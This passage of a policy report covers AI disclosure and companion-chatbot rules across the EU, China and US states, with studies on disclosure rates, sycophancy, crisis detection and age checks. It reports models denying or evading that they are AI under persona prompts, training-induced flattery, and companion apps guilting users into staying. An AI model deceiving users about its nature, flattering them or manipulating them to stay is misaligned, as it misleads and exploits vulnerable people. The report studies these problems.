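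A mark in the content helps people who come across it later and may never have used the system. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to make the output machine-readable as AI-generated, for example with a watermark or metadata. They must also give people a way to detect the mark. Source code and very short outputs are exempt. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and material generated before August needs no mark.

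The marks do little during a conversation. A caller can't inspect the audio for a watermark while talking, and software that checks streaming audio in real time is still difficult to build. Metadata is easy to remove, so the Commission accepts metadata marks on their own only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the vehicle. Visibly labelling deep fakes is a separate duty that falls on whoever uses the system professionally. Someone who makes a family Christmas card with a deep fake therefore doesn't have to label it, but the system's provider must still mark the image.

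The remaining approach is to have the model tell the truth when someone asks whether it is human. Gausen and colleagues favour this as a minimum guarantee. It works over the telephone, inside someone else's app and wherever a label is missing, and it lets people enjoy a story without interruption. Under their proposal, a model playing a character could answer "yes" to "Are you my girlfriend?", since that is a role it can play, but it would have to step out of the story if asked whether it is human. It would not have to disclose that it is an AI when asked "What was your childhood like?" either, although a lonely user might learn more from an honest answer to that question.

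They also considered a fixed phrase that would always make a model identify itself as an AI, but rejected it because people would have to know the phrase, slight variations might fail, and anyone trying to disable the behaviour would know what to target. The main limitation of their own proposal is that it helps only people who ask whether they are dealing with an AI, which a parent who hears a child's cloned voice begging for ransom money is unlikely to do.

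### How often models admit it

Gausen and colleagues tested how reliable such answers are by questioning six models in text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B and Hume's EVI, which is built for voice. They combined 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", with 35 system prompts and ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. They also asked GPT-4o and EVI the questions aloud in six synthetic voices, for 42,000 spoken tests per model.

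The system prompts came in four types. The simplest instructed the model to be a helpful assistant. The role-play prompts gave it a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. A stricter set added that it must never break character, and the strictest instructed it never to say it was an AI. GPT-4o then graded the replies, counting both evasive replies and outright claims to be human as failures. In a sample of 200 replies, its grades differed from those of human reviewers only twice.

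| Instruction to the model | How often it disclosed, in text |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always for most models; much less for Hume's EVI |
| Play a named person | Under 50% for most models |
| Play the person and never break character | Lower still |
| Never say you are an AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

The second row matters most for ordinary products. Nobody told these models to deceive anyone, but when given just a character's name and age, most of them failed more than half the time to disclose that they were AI. A 200-word description of the character generally made them disclose less often. Developers of companion and role-play apps routinely write such descriptions.

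An obvious remedy is to begin the system prompt with "Always disclose you are AI when asked." Gausen and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o and EVI. In text, it improved GPT-4o's disclosure only with the plain assistant prompts, but in voice it improved disclosure with every type of prompt. When the prompt also contained an order never to admit being an AI, disclosure stayed below 25% and was often zero. Gausen and colleagues suggest more thorough measures, including training that rewards honest answers about identity and filters that detect the question and correct the reply.

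These tests used single questions in English, and much newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact rates are a poor guide to products on sale in December 2026. The mechanism is likely to last longer, because developers still train models to follow the instructions of the company that builds the app, including instructions to adopt a persona. Gausen and colleagues describe disclosure by the model as the one method that companies further down the chain cannot remove on their own. Their results show that this would be true only of a model trained to disclose that it is an AI, and a company that holds the weights could train that behaviour away.

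For the start-up with the role-play app, this means that a duty about the interface depends on how the model behaves. Washington will require it to take reasonable measures to stop its characters from claiming to be human, even when a user asks. Connecticut has the same requirement, and it applies whether or not a reasonable person would be fooled. The EU guidelines go further and call for disclosure when someone asks. A character that answers the question with "That's kinda deep for me" has arguably not broken Washington's rule, but it has not met the EU guidelines. A label alone will not satisfy these provisions, but the start-up can add a filter or choose a model that answers honestly under a persona.

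### What people do once they know

The Commission gives two reasons for the duty. People who know they are dealing with an AI can adjust how much they trust it, and they are harder to deceive. Experiments support the reason about deception better than the one about trust.

In a study of sales calls, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to a human caller or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not reveal what it was, it sold as well as experienced staff and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%, because customers found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure led customers to discount a caller that was performing well, so the change in their behaviour was not simply an improvement in judgement.

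The result was different for persuasive writing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the message was, although about 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

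The two results are compatible. A customer on the telephone is partly judging the caller, so learning that the caller is a machine matters, while a reader can weigh an argument without caring who wrote it. But the argument may contain a false claim that the reader can't check, and labelling the text as AI-written doesn't help with that.

Labels also affect emotional support. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that people felt more heard after reading AI-written responses to their problems than after reading human-written ones, but less heard when they believed a response came from an AI. Some of the comfort that users take from an AI companion may depend on not thinking about what it is. That is an argument for telling them, but also a reason to expect that telling them will hurt.

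People who know they are talking to an AI don't necessarily become more guarded. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people talk about their feelings or about neutral facts with a partner described as either a chatbot or a person. A person wrote the replies in both cases. Talking about feelings did participants as much good when they believed the partner was a chatbot as when they believed it was a person. Other research suggests that people can be more willing to confide in a machine because they don't expect it to judge them. A label may therefore not stop teenagers from telling an AI companion their secrets, as some privacy advocates might hope.

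### Whether reminders can do harm

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that people who seek out a companion chatbot already know it is artificial and become attached anyway. If part of the appeal is confiding in something that can't judge them, a reminder could strengthen the attachment. For an isolated person, hearing that their only source of support is not human may deepen the loneliness that led them to it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about reminders that arrive during a conversation about distress.

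This argument draws on earlier research on attachment and self-disclosure, not on a trial of the reminders that New York or Washington requires. It is plausible for adults who know their companion is an AI. It is weaker for young children and for people who have lost track of what is real, since they may not already know they are talking to an AI. Reminders on a fixed schedule treat all these users the same and can arrive at a bad moment. An operator could delay a notice by a few minutes to avoid such a moment if the law allowed it.

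China's rule comes closer to a targeted approach, because signs of dependence trigger the identity reminder. But users who show those signs are also the ones for whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect a reminder to be most painful. Connecticut's permanent label doesn't interrupt anyone, but users stop noticing it. Operators could compare these designs on their own services, measuring distress and time spent as well as whether users noticed the disclosure. Until somebody does, the choice between a one-hour and a three-hour reminder interval rests on little more than intuition.

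### The free-speech objection in the United States

A US law that makes a company say something may violate the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Lamo and Calo's *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) applies this objection to bots. California had just passed an earlier law against bots that deceive people to sell goods or sway votes. People also use bots for satire, art and political comment, where disclosing that the speaker is a bot can spoil the effect. Enforcement can also threaten anonymity, because an anonymous author accused of being a bot may have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise.

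The usual reply relies on *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let a state require lawyers to say in their advertisements that clients might owe costs. Under that decision, a state may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they offer if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "This is an AI" is about as factual as a disclosure can be. A company selling an AI companion also has no anonymity to protect.

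The reply has limits. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against California's mandatory notices for pregnancy centres. One notice had to appear in advertisements in as many as 13 languages, a burden the Court found the state had not justified. The operator of an AI companion could make a similar complaint about hourly notices to users who already know they are talking to an AI. Connecticut's law is less vulnerable to this objection than Washington's, because it requires a notice only where a reasonable person would be misled and lets a small permanent label replace repeated notices.

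Other compelled statements are more open to legal challenge than the identity notice. California requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", as Morgan Lewis reports. That warning and advice to take a break are both closer to judgements than facts. The ban on characters claiming to be human restricts what a program may say in a fiction that the user has asked for. A state would have the strongest case for the ban if it applied only when a user sincerely asks whether the character is human, along the lines that Gausen and colleagues propose.

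### Why knowing is not enough

Disclosure can largely secure the first safety property on services whose operators obey the law, if people notice the label and the model doesn't contradict it. It can also help trace harmful use if agents reliably name the person they act for and marks survive in the content. It does nothing for the properties that depend on the model itself. For example, someone who wants help with a biological weapon already knows they are asking an AI, and a notice doesn't make the answer less useful.

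Telling people that they are dealing with an AI also gives them little help in judging accuracy. The same label appears above a correct answer about a medicine and above a dangerous mistake, so readers can't use it to distinguish the two. They may take the wrong dose if they trust both answers, or lose the benefit of the correct one if they distrust both. To do better, they would need to know how often the system is wrong about questions like theirs, which none of the notices described here has to include.

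An AI companion can flatter a lonely teenager or plead with them not to leave even if the screen always shows that it is an AI. Washington's legislature evidently saw this, because the section that requires hourly notices for minors also restricts excessive praise, simulated loneliness and encouragement to keep secrets from parents.

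## Rules on how a chatbot may treat its users

Washington's limits on praise and simulated loneliness belong to a newer group of rules, which govern what a chatbot does during a conversation. Most of these rules concern the third safety property, that the service does not exploit vulnerable users, and some concern the second, that users can stop or leave. The company that runs the service can comply with some rules by adding a button or pop-up, but complying with others depends on how the developer trained the model.

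### China's measures

China's July 2026 measures on emotional interaction services contain the most complete set of these rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China uses Article 8 to ban content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm, along with verbal abuse that damages a user's mental health. Providers may not cater to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. These bans protect both adults and children, and Article 8 adds a loosely worded ban for minors on content that might lead them to copy unsafe acts, suffer extreme mood swings or pick up bad habits.

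Article 10 prohibits a provider from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company that paid its staff according to how long lonely users stayed online would risk breaching this article even if none of its chatbot's messages broke Article 8.

Article 13 requires a graded response to distress. If a provider notices extreme mood swings, the chatbot must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same applies when a user faces a serious financial loss, for example in a scam. Article 12 requires providers to ask for these contact details when users register. A draft from December 2025 would have required a human to take over the conversation in a suicidal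 crisis, but the final text does not specify the form of help.

Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. Providers must also offer a minors' mode with optional time limits and periodic reminders of reality. They must let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. The article sets no maximum number of hours. Article 17, which Latham & Watkins groups with the protections for minors, covers only minors' personal data.

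Article 18 contains the two-hour reminder about time spent. Article 19 requires providers to give users an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there.

### New York's twelve categories

New York already requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. The state's October 2026 law adds much more detailed limits for minors from 1 January. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". The right-hand column below shows where an engineer would probably start.

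| | What the chatbot may not do with a minor | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|
| a | Suggest that it is human, alive or has feelings, including as a fictional character | Instructions and list of characters |
| b | Imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | Instructions |
| c | Present personal opinions or make emotional appeals | Instructions, then training |
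| d | Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | Training |
| e | Raise the user's emotions unprompted | Instructions |
| f | Use health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Stored memory |
| g | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Screen and instructions |
| h | Simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies | Depends on the rule |
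| i | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Filter and training |
| j | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from adults or professionals | Filter and instructions |
| k | Put engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Training goals |
| l | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit material | Filter |

An operator must withhold these features from any user whose age it has not checked by an approved method. Tools for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a general-purpose assistant doesn't qualify for that exemption. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

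Several categories would prohibit chatbot uses that few parents object to. A history app in which a chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln probably falls under category (a), because Lincoln was human. A maths tutor that introduces itself as "your tutor" may fall under (b).

Categories (e) and (f) may also make it harder to detect a crisis. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions self-harm on Monday and on Tuesday asks for help with an essay about feeling worthless. A counsellor would connect the two. Category (f) bars the chatbot from using what it learned on Monday, with no exception for safety, and category (e) would discourage it from asking how the student is feeling. New York's older law still requires the suicide protocol, but an operator that follows both laws literally has to judge each day's messages almost in isolation.

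### California's two laws and Connecticut's test

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) is narrower. It bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline, but the operator doesn't have to contact anyone. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A written erotic role-play may contain neither, so the law covers less than a parent might assume. It also has no rule on flattery or dependence.

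Lawmakers added to this in 2026 with SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The law imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It also calls for default settings that only a parent can change (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*). Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Independent auditors will check compliance, Levy reports. OpenAI supported the bill, and the state senate passed an earlier version 39–0 (California Assembly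 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *Companion chatbots*).

Connecticut's law allows operators to offer companion chatbots to minors if they have measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. DLA Piper (2026) described the law as much stricter, reporting that it forbids offering a companion to a minor if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" these harms. Tobey and colleagues repeated this in September. The enacted law has no such test, though an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill had one.

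The difference matters because almost any general-purpose model can produce almost any sentence. A developer can make a harmful reply rare but can't show that it will never occur. California's *AB 1064* (2025) used a similar test. It would have barred companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, and Governor Newsom vetoed it because such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. Connecticut's final wording avoids that problem but creates another, because the industry has no settled standard for how rarely a chatbot should flatter a child. If most companies do badly, the wording could excuse them all.

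Connecticut's law bars companion chatbots from engaging in romantic or sexual interaction with minors, discouraging them from seeking help, or using manipulative techniques intended to prolong the conversation. The law lists eight such techniques, including excessive praise, hints that the user must spend money to keep the relationship, and simulated guilt or loneliness when the user wants to leave. Unlike New York's ban on flattery, Connecticut's ban on excessive praise applies only when the praise is meant to prolong the conversation. A chatbot that praises every poem a child writes might therefore break New York's law but comply with Connecticut's.

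The EU has no comparable list. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for going to bed would rarely cause that much harm in one evening, though it might over months.

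### From the screen to the model

Exit buttons, break reminders and parental controls are ordinary software. To comply with Article 19, an engineer can write a rule that recognises "log out" or "stop" and ends the session before the message reaches the model. A timer can enforce a daily limit in the same way. These changes work with any model, and a small start-up can make them in days.

Providers usually need a filter to control sexual content. Explicit pictures are fairly easy to recognise, but romance is harder. "I missed you today" is more likely to be romantic after fifty messages of courtship than when it comes from a homework helper, so the filter has to take the conversation into account. To comply with China's ban on virtual partners and relatives, a provider would first delete "boyfriend" and "mother" from the app's list of characters. A child can still ask one of the remaining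 characters to play a mother, so the system's instructions have to forbid it, and the model has to follow them even after several hours of persuasion.

In a crisis protocol, a classifier, usually a small separate model, gives each message a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software shows a hotline number and may also pass the conversation to a more cautious model. Another filter checks the reply. The app firm can build all of this itself, but the quality of the reply still depends heavily on the model's training.

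### One flag in eight

A crisis detector can miss users who are in crisis or flag users who are not, and without a better detector, its operator can reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. At ChatGPT's scale, either kind could affect many people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If that share still holds, that is about 1.8 million people a week.

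As an illustration, a good detector might have 95% sensitivity, meaning it catches 95 of every 100 people at risk, and 99% specificity, meaning it correctly ignores 99 of every 100 people who are not.

Rightly flagged: 1.8 million × 0.95 = 1.71 million

Wrongly flagged: 1,198.2 million × 0.01 = 11.98 million

Share of flags that are right: 1.71 ÷ (1.71 + 11.98) = 12.5%

About one flag in eight is right, and the detector still misses 90,000 people at risk. Most flags are wrong because so few users are at risk. If 1% of users were at risk, about half of the same detector's flags would be right. A companion app where many users are distressed could therefore get more reliable flags than a general assistant using the same detector.

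The 99% also has to hold for a whole week of use. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, someone who sent 50 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. But the errors would cluster, because people who write crime fiction or ask about a friend's illness set off the detector repeatedly.

A hotline notice is acceptable even if only one in eight of the people who see it, or 1.7 million, might need the number. The other 12 million lose a few seconds, though some may find the notice insulting. False alarms would do more harm under a duty to contact guardians. Seven of eight calls would alarm a family over a short story, a song lyric or a bad joke. A call could also reveal that a teenager is gay, or warn an abusive parent that the child has been talking. Teenagers who hear about such calls may stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one that doesn't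 make them. California's duty covers only minors, so it would lead to far fewer than 13.7 million calls, but the proportion of false alarms would be similar unless teenagers are at much higher risk than the average user.

Operators can reduce the false alarms by checking each flag with a second detector. If it confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the wrong ones, 1.54 million correct flags and 0.6 million wrong ones would remain. The remaining flags would be right 72% of the time, but the two detectors together would miss 261,000 people at risk. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a message ambiguous enough to mislead one detector may well mislead the other.

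Human review is more helpful but also more expensive. At five minutes per flag, reviewing 13.7 million flags a week would take about 28,500 people working full time. Reviewing only flags from teenagers' accounts is much more practical, and OpenAI began doing so in September 2025 for accounts linked to a parent's. Its staff look at flagged conversations and notify the parent if they see signs of acute distress.

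Article 13 of China's measures requires providers to contact someone only when the danger is clearly evident, so they can set a high threshold for calls and a low one for calming replies. They can also call an emergency contact instead of a guardian, which helps if the guardian is causing the problem. California's duty to alert parents is sound in principle, since a parent who is told in time can save a child's life. It will work much better if operators send alerts only after a second check.

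### How chatbots respond in a crisis

Detecting self-harm content in a user's messages helps only if the detection leads to action. The complaint that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI alleges that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nobody ended the conversations or alerted the family.

Tests of chatbots' replies give mixed results. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate how risky it would be to directly answer each of 30 questions about suicide. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions in the highest risk group. In the next group down, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini also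 tended to avoid harmless questions about suicide statistics.

Smaller services did worse. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025), Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent 29 chatbots a series of messages that signalled growing suicidal risk. None met the full criteria for an adequate response, and 14 were inadequate even by relaxed criteria. One common failing was not giving an emergency number for the right country, which an engineer can fix with a lookup table.

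Developers have made progress since. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired reply in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%.

Safeguards can also become less reliable as a conversation grows, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. The company said ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later offer an answer that broke its rules. Anthropic reported in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 56% of test conversations with several turns. For its successor, Opus 4.5, the figures were 98.6% and 86%. The longer conversations were also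 harder in other ways, for instance because the risk emerged gradually, so length doesn't explain the whole gap.

A company could therefore pass a test of single messages and still fail the users most at risk, who tend to have long conversations. SB 243 and Connecticut's act both require "evidence-based methods", but neither specifies whether the evidence must come from long conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Connecticut doesn't define the term. A regulator could fairly easily make sure long conversations are tested by asking for results at, say, 1, 20 and 200 messages.

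### Flattery comes from training

Flattery is harder for an app firm to remove, because it often starts in training. In a common training method, people compare two replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the replies they prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined a large set of such comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. All five assistants it tested were sycophantic. For example, they gave warmer feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it.

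This happened in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem, and then restored the earlier version.

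Other companies' models have the same tendency. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with people who answered the same requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the model's replies more highly and were more willing to use it again.

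That last finding explains why lawmakers may be needed. A company that removes flattery makes its product less attractive in the short run, and its competitors may not follow. A rule that binds all of them reduces this disadvantage. If a developer retrains its model to satisfy New York's rule for minors, adults and users in other states will probably get the less flattering model too.

One problem with the rule is that training makes sycophantic replies less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose a role-play app sends 10,000 replies a day to minors in New York and 2% of them are sycophantic. If a court treated each of those as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 million a day. No sensible attorney general would ask for that much, but operators can't tell from the statute whether 2% is low enough. A published test with a maximum rate would be fairer to companies and easier to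 enforce.

China comes closest to regulating training explicitly. Article 11 of its measures requires providers that train or fine-tune models to use techniques that make a model's output safer, such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. Although the measures address services, this duty applies to the model.

### When the user says goodbye

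Companion apps often reply manipulatively when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. Across five of them, 37% of the replies used a tactic such as guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or ignoring the goodbye, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness service called Flourish, used none, so a companion app can evidently work without these tactics.

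In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The most coercive replies also made people more likely to say they would leave the app for good. A company that tracks only session length would notice the longer sessions long before it noticed the lost users.

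An exit rule by itself does little about this. Software that waits for a keyword will pass a message like "I should get some sleep" to the model, because the user has not asked to log out. If the model replies with a plea to stay, the user may not press the exit button, even though it still works. Connecticut's rule addresses the problem more directly because it bans simulated distress in response to "any indication" that a minor wants to stop. To comply, the start-up with the role-play app could instruct its characters to accept every goodbye, or run a filter over replies to farewells. Because those replies are short and easy to identify, this is one of the few rules about manipulation that a small firm can largely satisfy without retraining a model.

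### Breaks and time limits

The nearest good evidence on break reminders comes from other products and isn't encouraging. After TikTok introduced a prompt for teenagers who had used it for 60 minutes in a day, average daily use fell only from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky that NPR reported in 2024. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) compared 400,000 online slot machine sessions before and 400,000 after the operator added a pop-up at the thousandth consecutive game. Nine times as many gamblers stopped at that point after the change, but they were still a small minority.

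A reminder every two or three hours also misses most sessions, because they end sooner. A teenager who talks to a companion for 90 minutes before school and 90 minutes at night will never see one under China's or California's interval.

Hard limits should have more effect on use of a single service because they end the session, but it is less certain that they reduce overall use. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed over 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. The data did not distinguish minors from adults, so an effect on minors alone might have been hard to see. Some children may also have borrowed an adult's account, which would be just as easy with a chatbot.

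It is also unclear how much harm comes from the time people spend with chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults, in which people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. A time limit would help if heavy use causes the harm, but otherwise it might deprive lonely people of some company and give them nothing in its place.

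### The objection that the rules are vague or restrict useful support

The Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, opposed an earlier version of New York's bill. The group argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the definitions are overbroad and would effectively ban minors from educational and general-purpose tools. Levy quotes a milder criticism from Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The same praise, such as a teacher's "well done", can be flattery or accurate feedback, depending on the quality of the essay.

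Companies facing large fines may respond to such doubts by making their chatbots cold or having them refuse to discuss feelings at all, and some users would lose something they value. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The study had no comparison group, and people who had bad experiences may have left the app before the survey. Even so, a rule that drove such users away from the only support they were willing to use could do serious harm.

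Common Sense Media's fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues for New York's law. It treats simulated companionship itself as the danger for children, which explains why the law's categories are so broad. Supporters can add that adults keep access to every feature once an operator has checked their age, and that a chatbot can still answer a child's questions, explain a mistake and suggest talking to someone. Broad standards are also normal in consumer law. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, so companies would face uncertain standards even without New York's law.

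That reply is convincing for the rules on secrecy, self-harm and pleas to stay, which describe recognisable conduct with little value to a child. It is weaker for the categories on opinions, emotional questions and memory, which also cover much ordinary help. A ban on opinions or flattery may also be unconstitutional. If a chatbot's replies count as speech, such a ban restricts speech because of its content, which US courts rarely allow. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI, a companion app, as protected speech, but the case was still at an early stage.

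New York's attorney general could clear up much of the vagueness by issuing rules. These could define flattery by example, set a maximum rate of it in a standard test, and state that a chatbot may remember earlier signs of self-harm to get a child help. Unless such rules are ready by 1 January, operators will have to work from the twelve categories as written.

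## Checking who the user is and keeping records of use

New York's limits on flattery and memory help minors only if an operator can tell who is a minor. A service can check people before giving them access, or record what they do and look for problems afterwards. Access checks mainly help protect vulnerable users and keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Records mainly help make harmful use traceable, which is the fourth safety property.

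### Estimating a user's age

Asking for a birth date stops few children, because a 13-year-old can type any year. Facial age estimation is harder to evade. The software estimates age from a selfie or short video and does not need a name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software on large collections of photographs. Its report cards, such as *cognitec 001*, give the average error in years and the false positive rate, which is the share of people below an age limit whom the software places at or above it.

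Age estimates are often wrong by a year or more, so an operator can't simply admit everyone who looks 18. Regula, which sells identity checks, describes a common solution called Challenge 25. The service admits anyone who appears to be at least 25 and asks everyone else for further proof, such as an identity document.

In May 2024, false positive rates in NIST's Challenge 25 test ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on the better photographs (Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST*). By May 2026, the best algorithm had reached 1.7%, give or take one percentage point (Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). At that rate, a role-play app with 100,000 users, 10,000 of them minors, would let about 170 minors through. If 30% of the adults look younger than 25, 27,000 adults would have to provide more proof.

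The operator could lower the threshold to spare some of those adults, but more minors would then pass. NIST measured this trade-off in 2014 with much older software. The best algorithm would have rejected 39% of people over 21 in order to catch 98% of people under 21.

It is hard to tell younger teenagers' ages from their faces. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that in October 2024 a leading algorithm correctly placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age group. China requires a guardian's consent at 13 but not at 14, and a selfie can't reliably show whether a child is 13 or 14. The tests used ordinary photographs, so they don't measure how often teenagers get in by using an older person's face.

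A document check uses a picture of a passport or driving licence, usually with a selfie. Software looks for signs of forgery, compares the two faces and reads the birth date. The resulting age is exact if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. NIST's age-estimation figures don't measure how often forged or borrowed documents pass these checks, or how many adults fail because they have no document.

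A service can also infer age from behaviour. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as how old the account is, when the user is active and what age they have stated. Adults wrongly classed as minors can correct the result with a selfie. OpenAI did not give an error rate in its announcement.

### When an operator has to check

New York has the strictest age rule of the US states discussed here. Most companion laws protect a user once the operator knows, or has reason to believe, that the user is a minor. New York requires the operator to establish that a user is an adult before offering the restricted features, as the law firm Fox Rothschild points out. The law still defines a "covered minor" by the operator's actual knowledge, and the Business Council complains that this creates two conflicting standards. In practice the stricter standard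 applies, because an operator that never asks about age still may not offer the features. An operator can avoid age checks by removing the restricted features for everyone in New York, as *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

Under the New York State Senate's text of the law, default rules apply until state regulations on checking methods take effect. Operators must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A user's own statement counts only if the user claims to be a minor. The operator must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it.

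California relies on the user's device to establish age. Its age assurance law requires an app to request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when the user downloads and opens it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the law treats a developer that receives this age signal as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that this chatbot law builds on the same system. If the signal doesn't reveal the user's age, the operator must use an age determination made under another state law.

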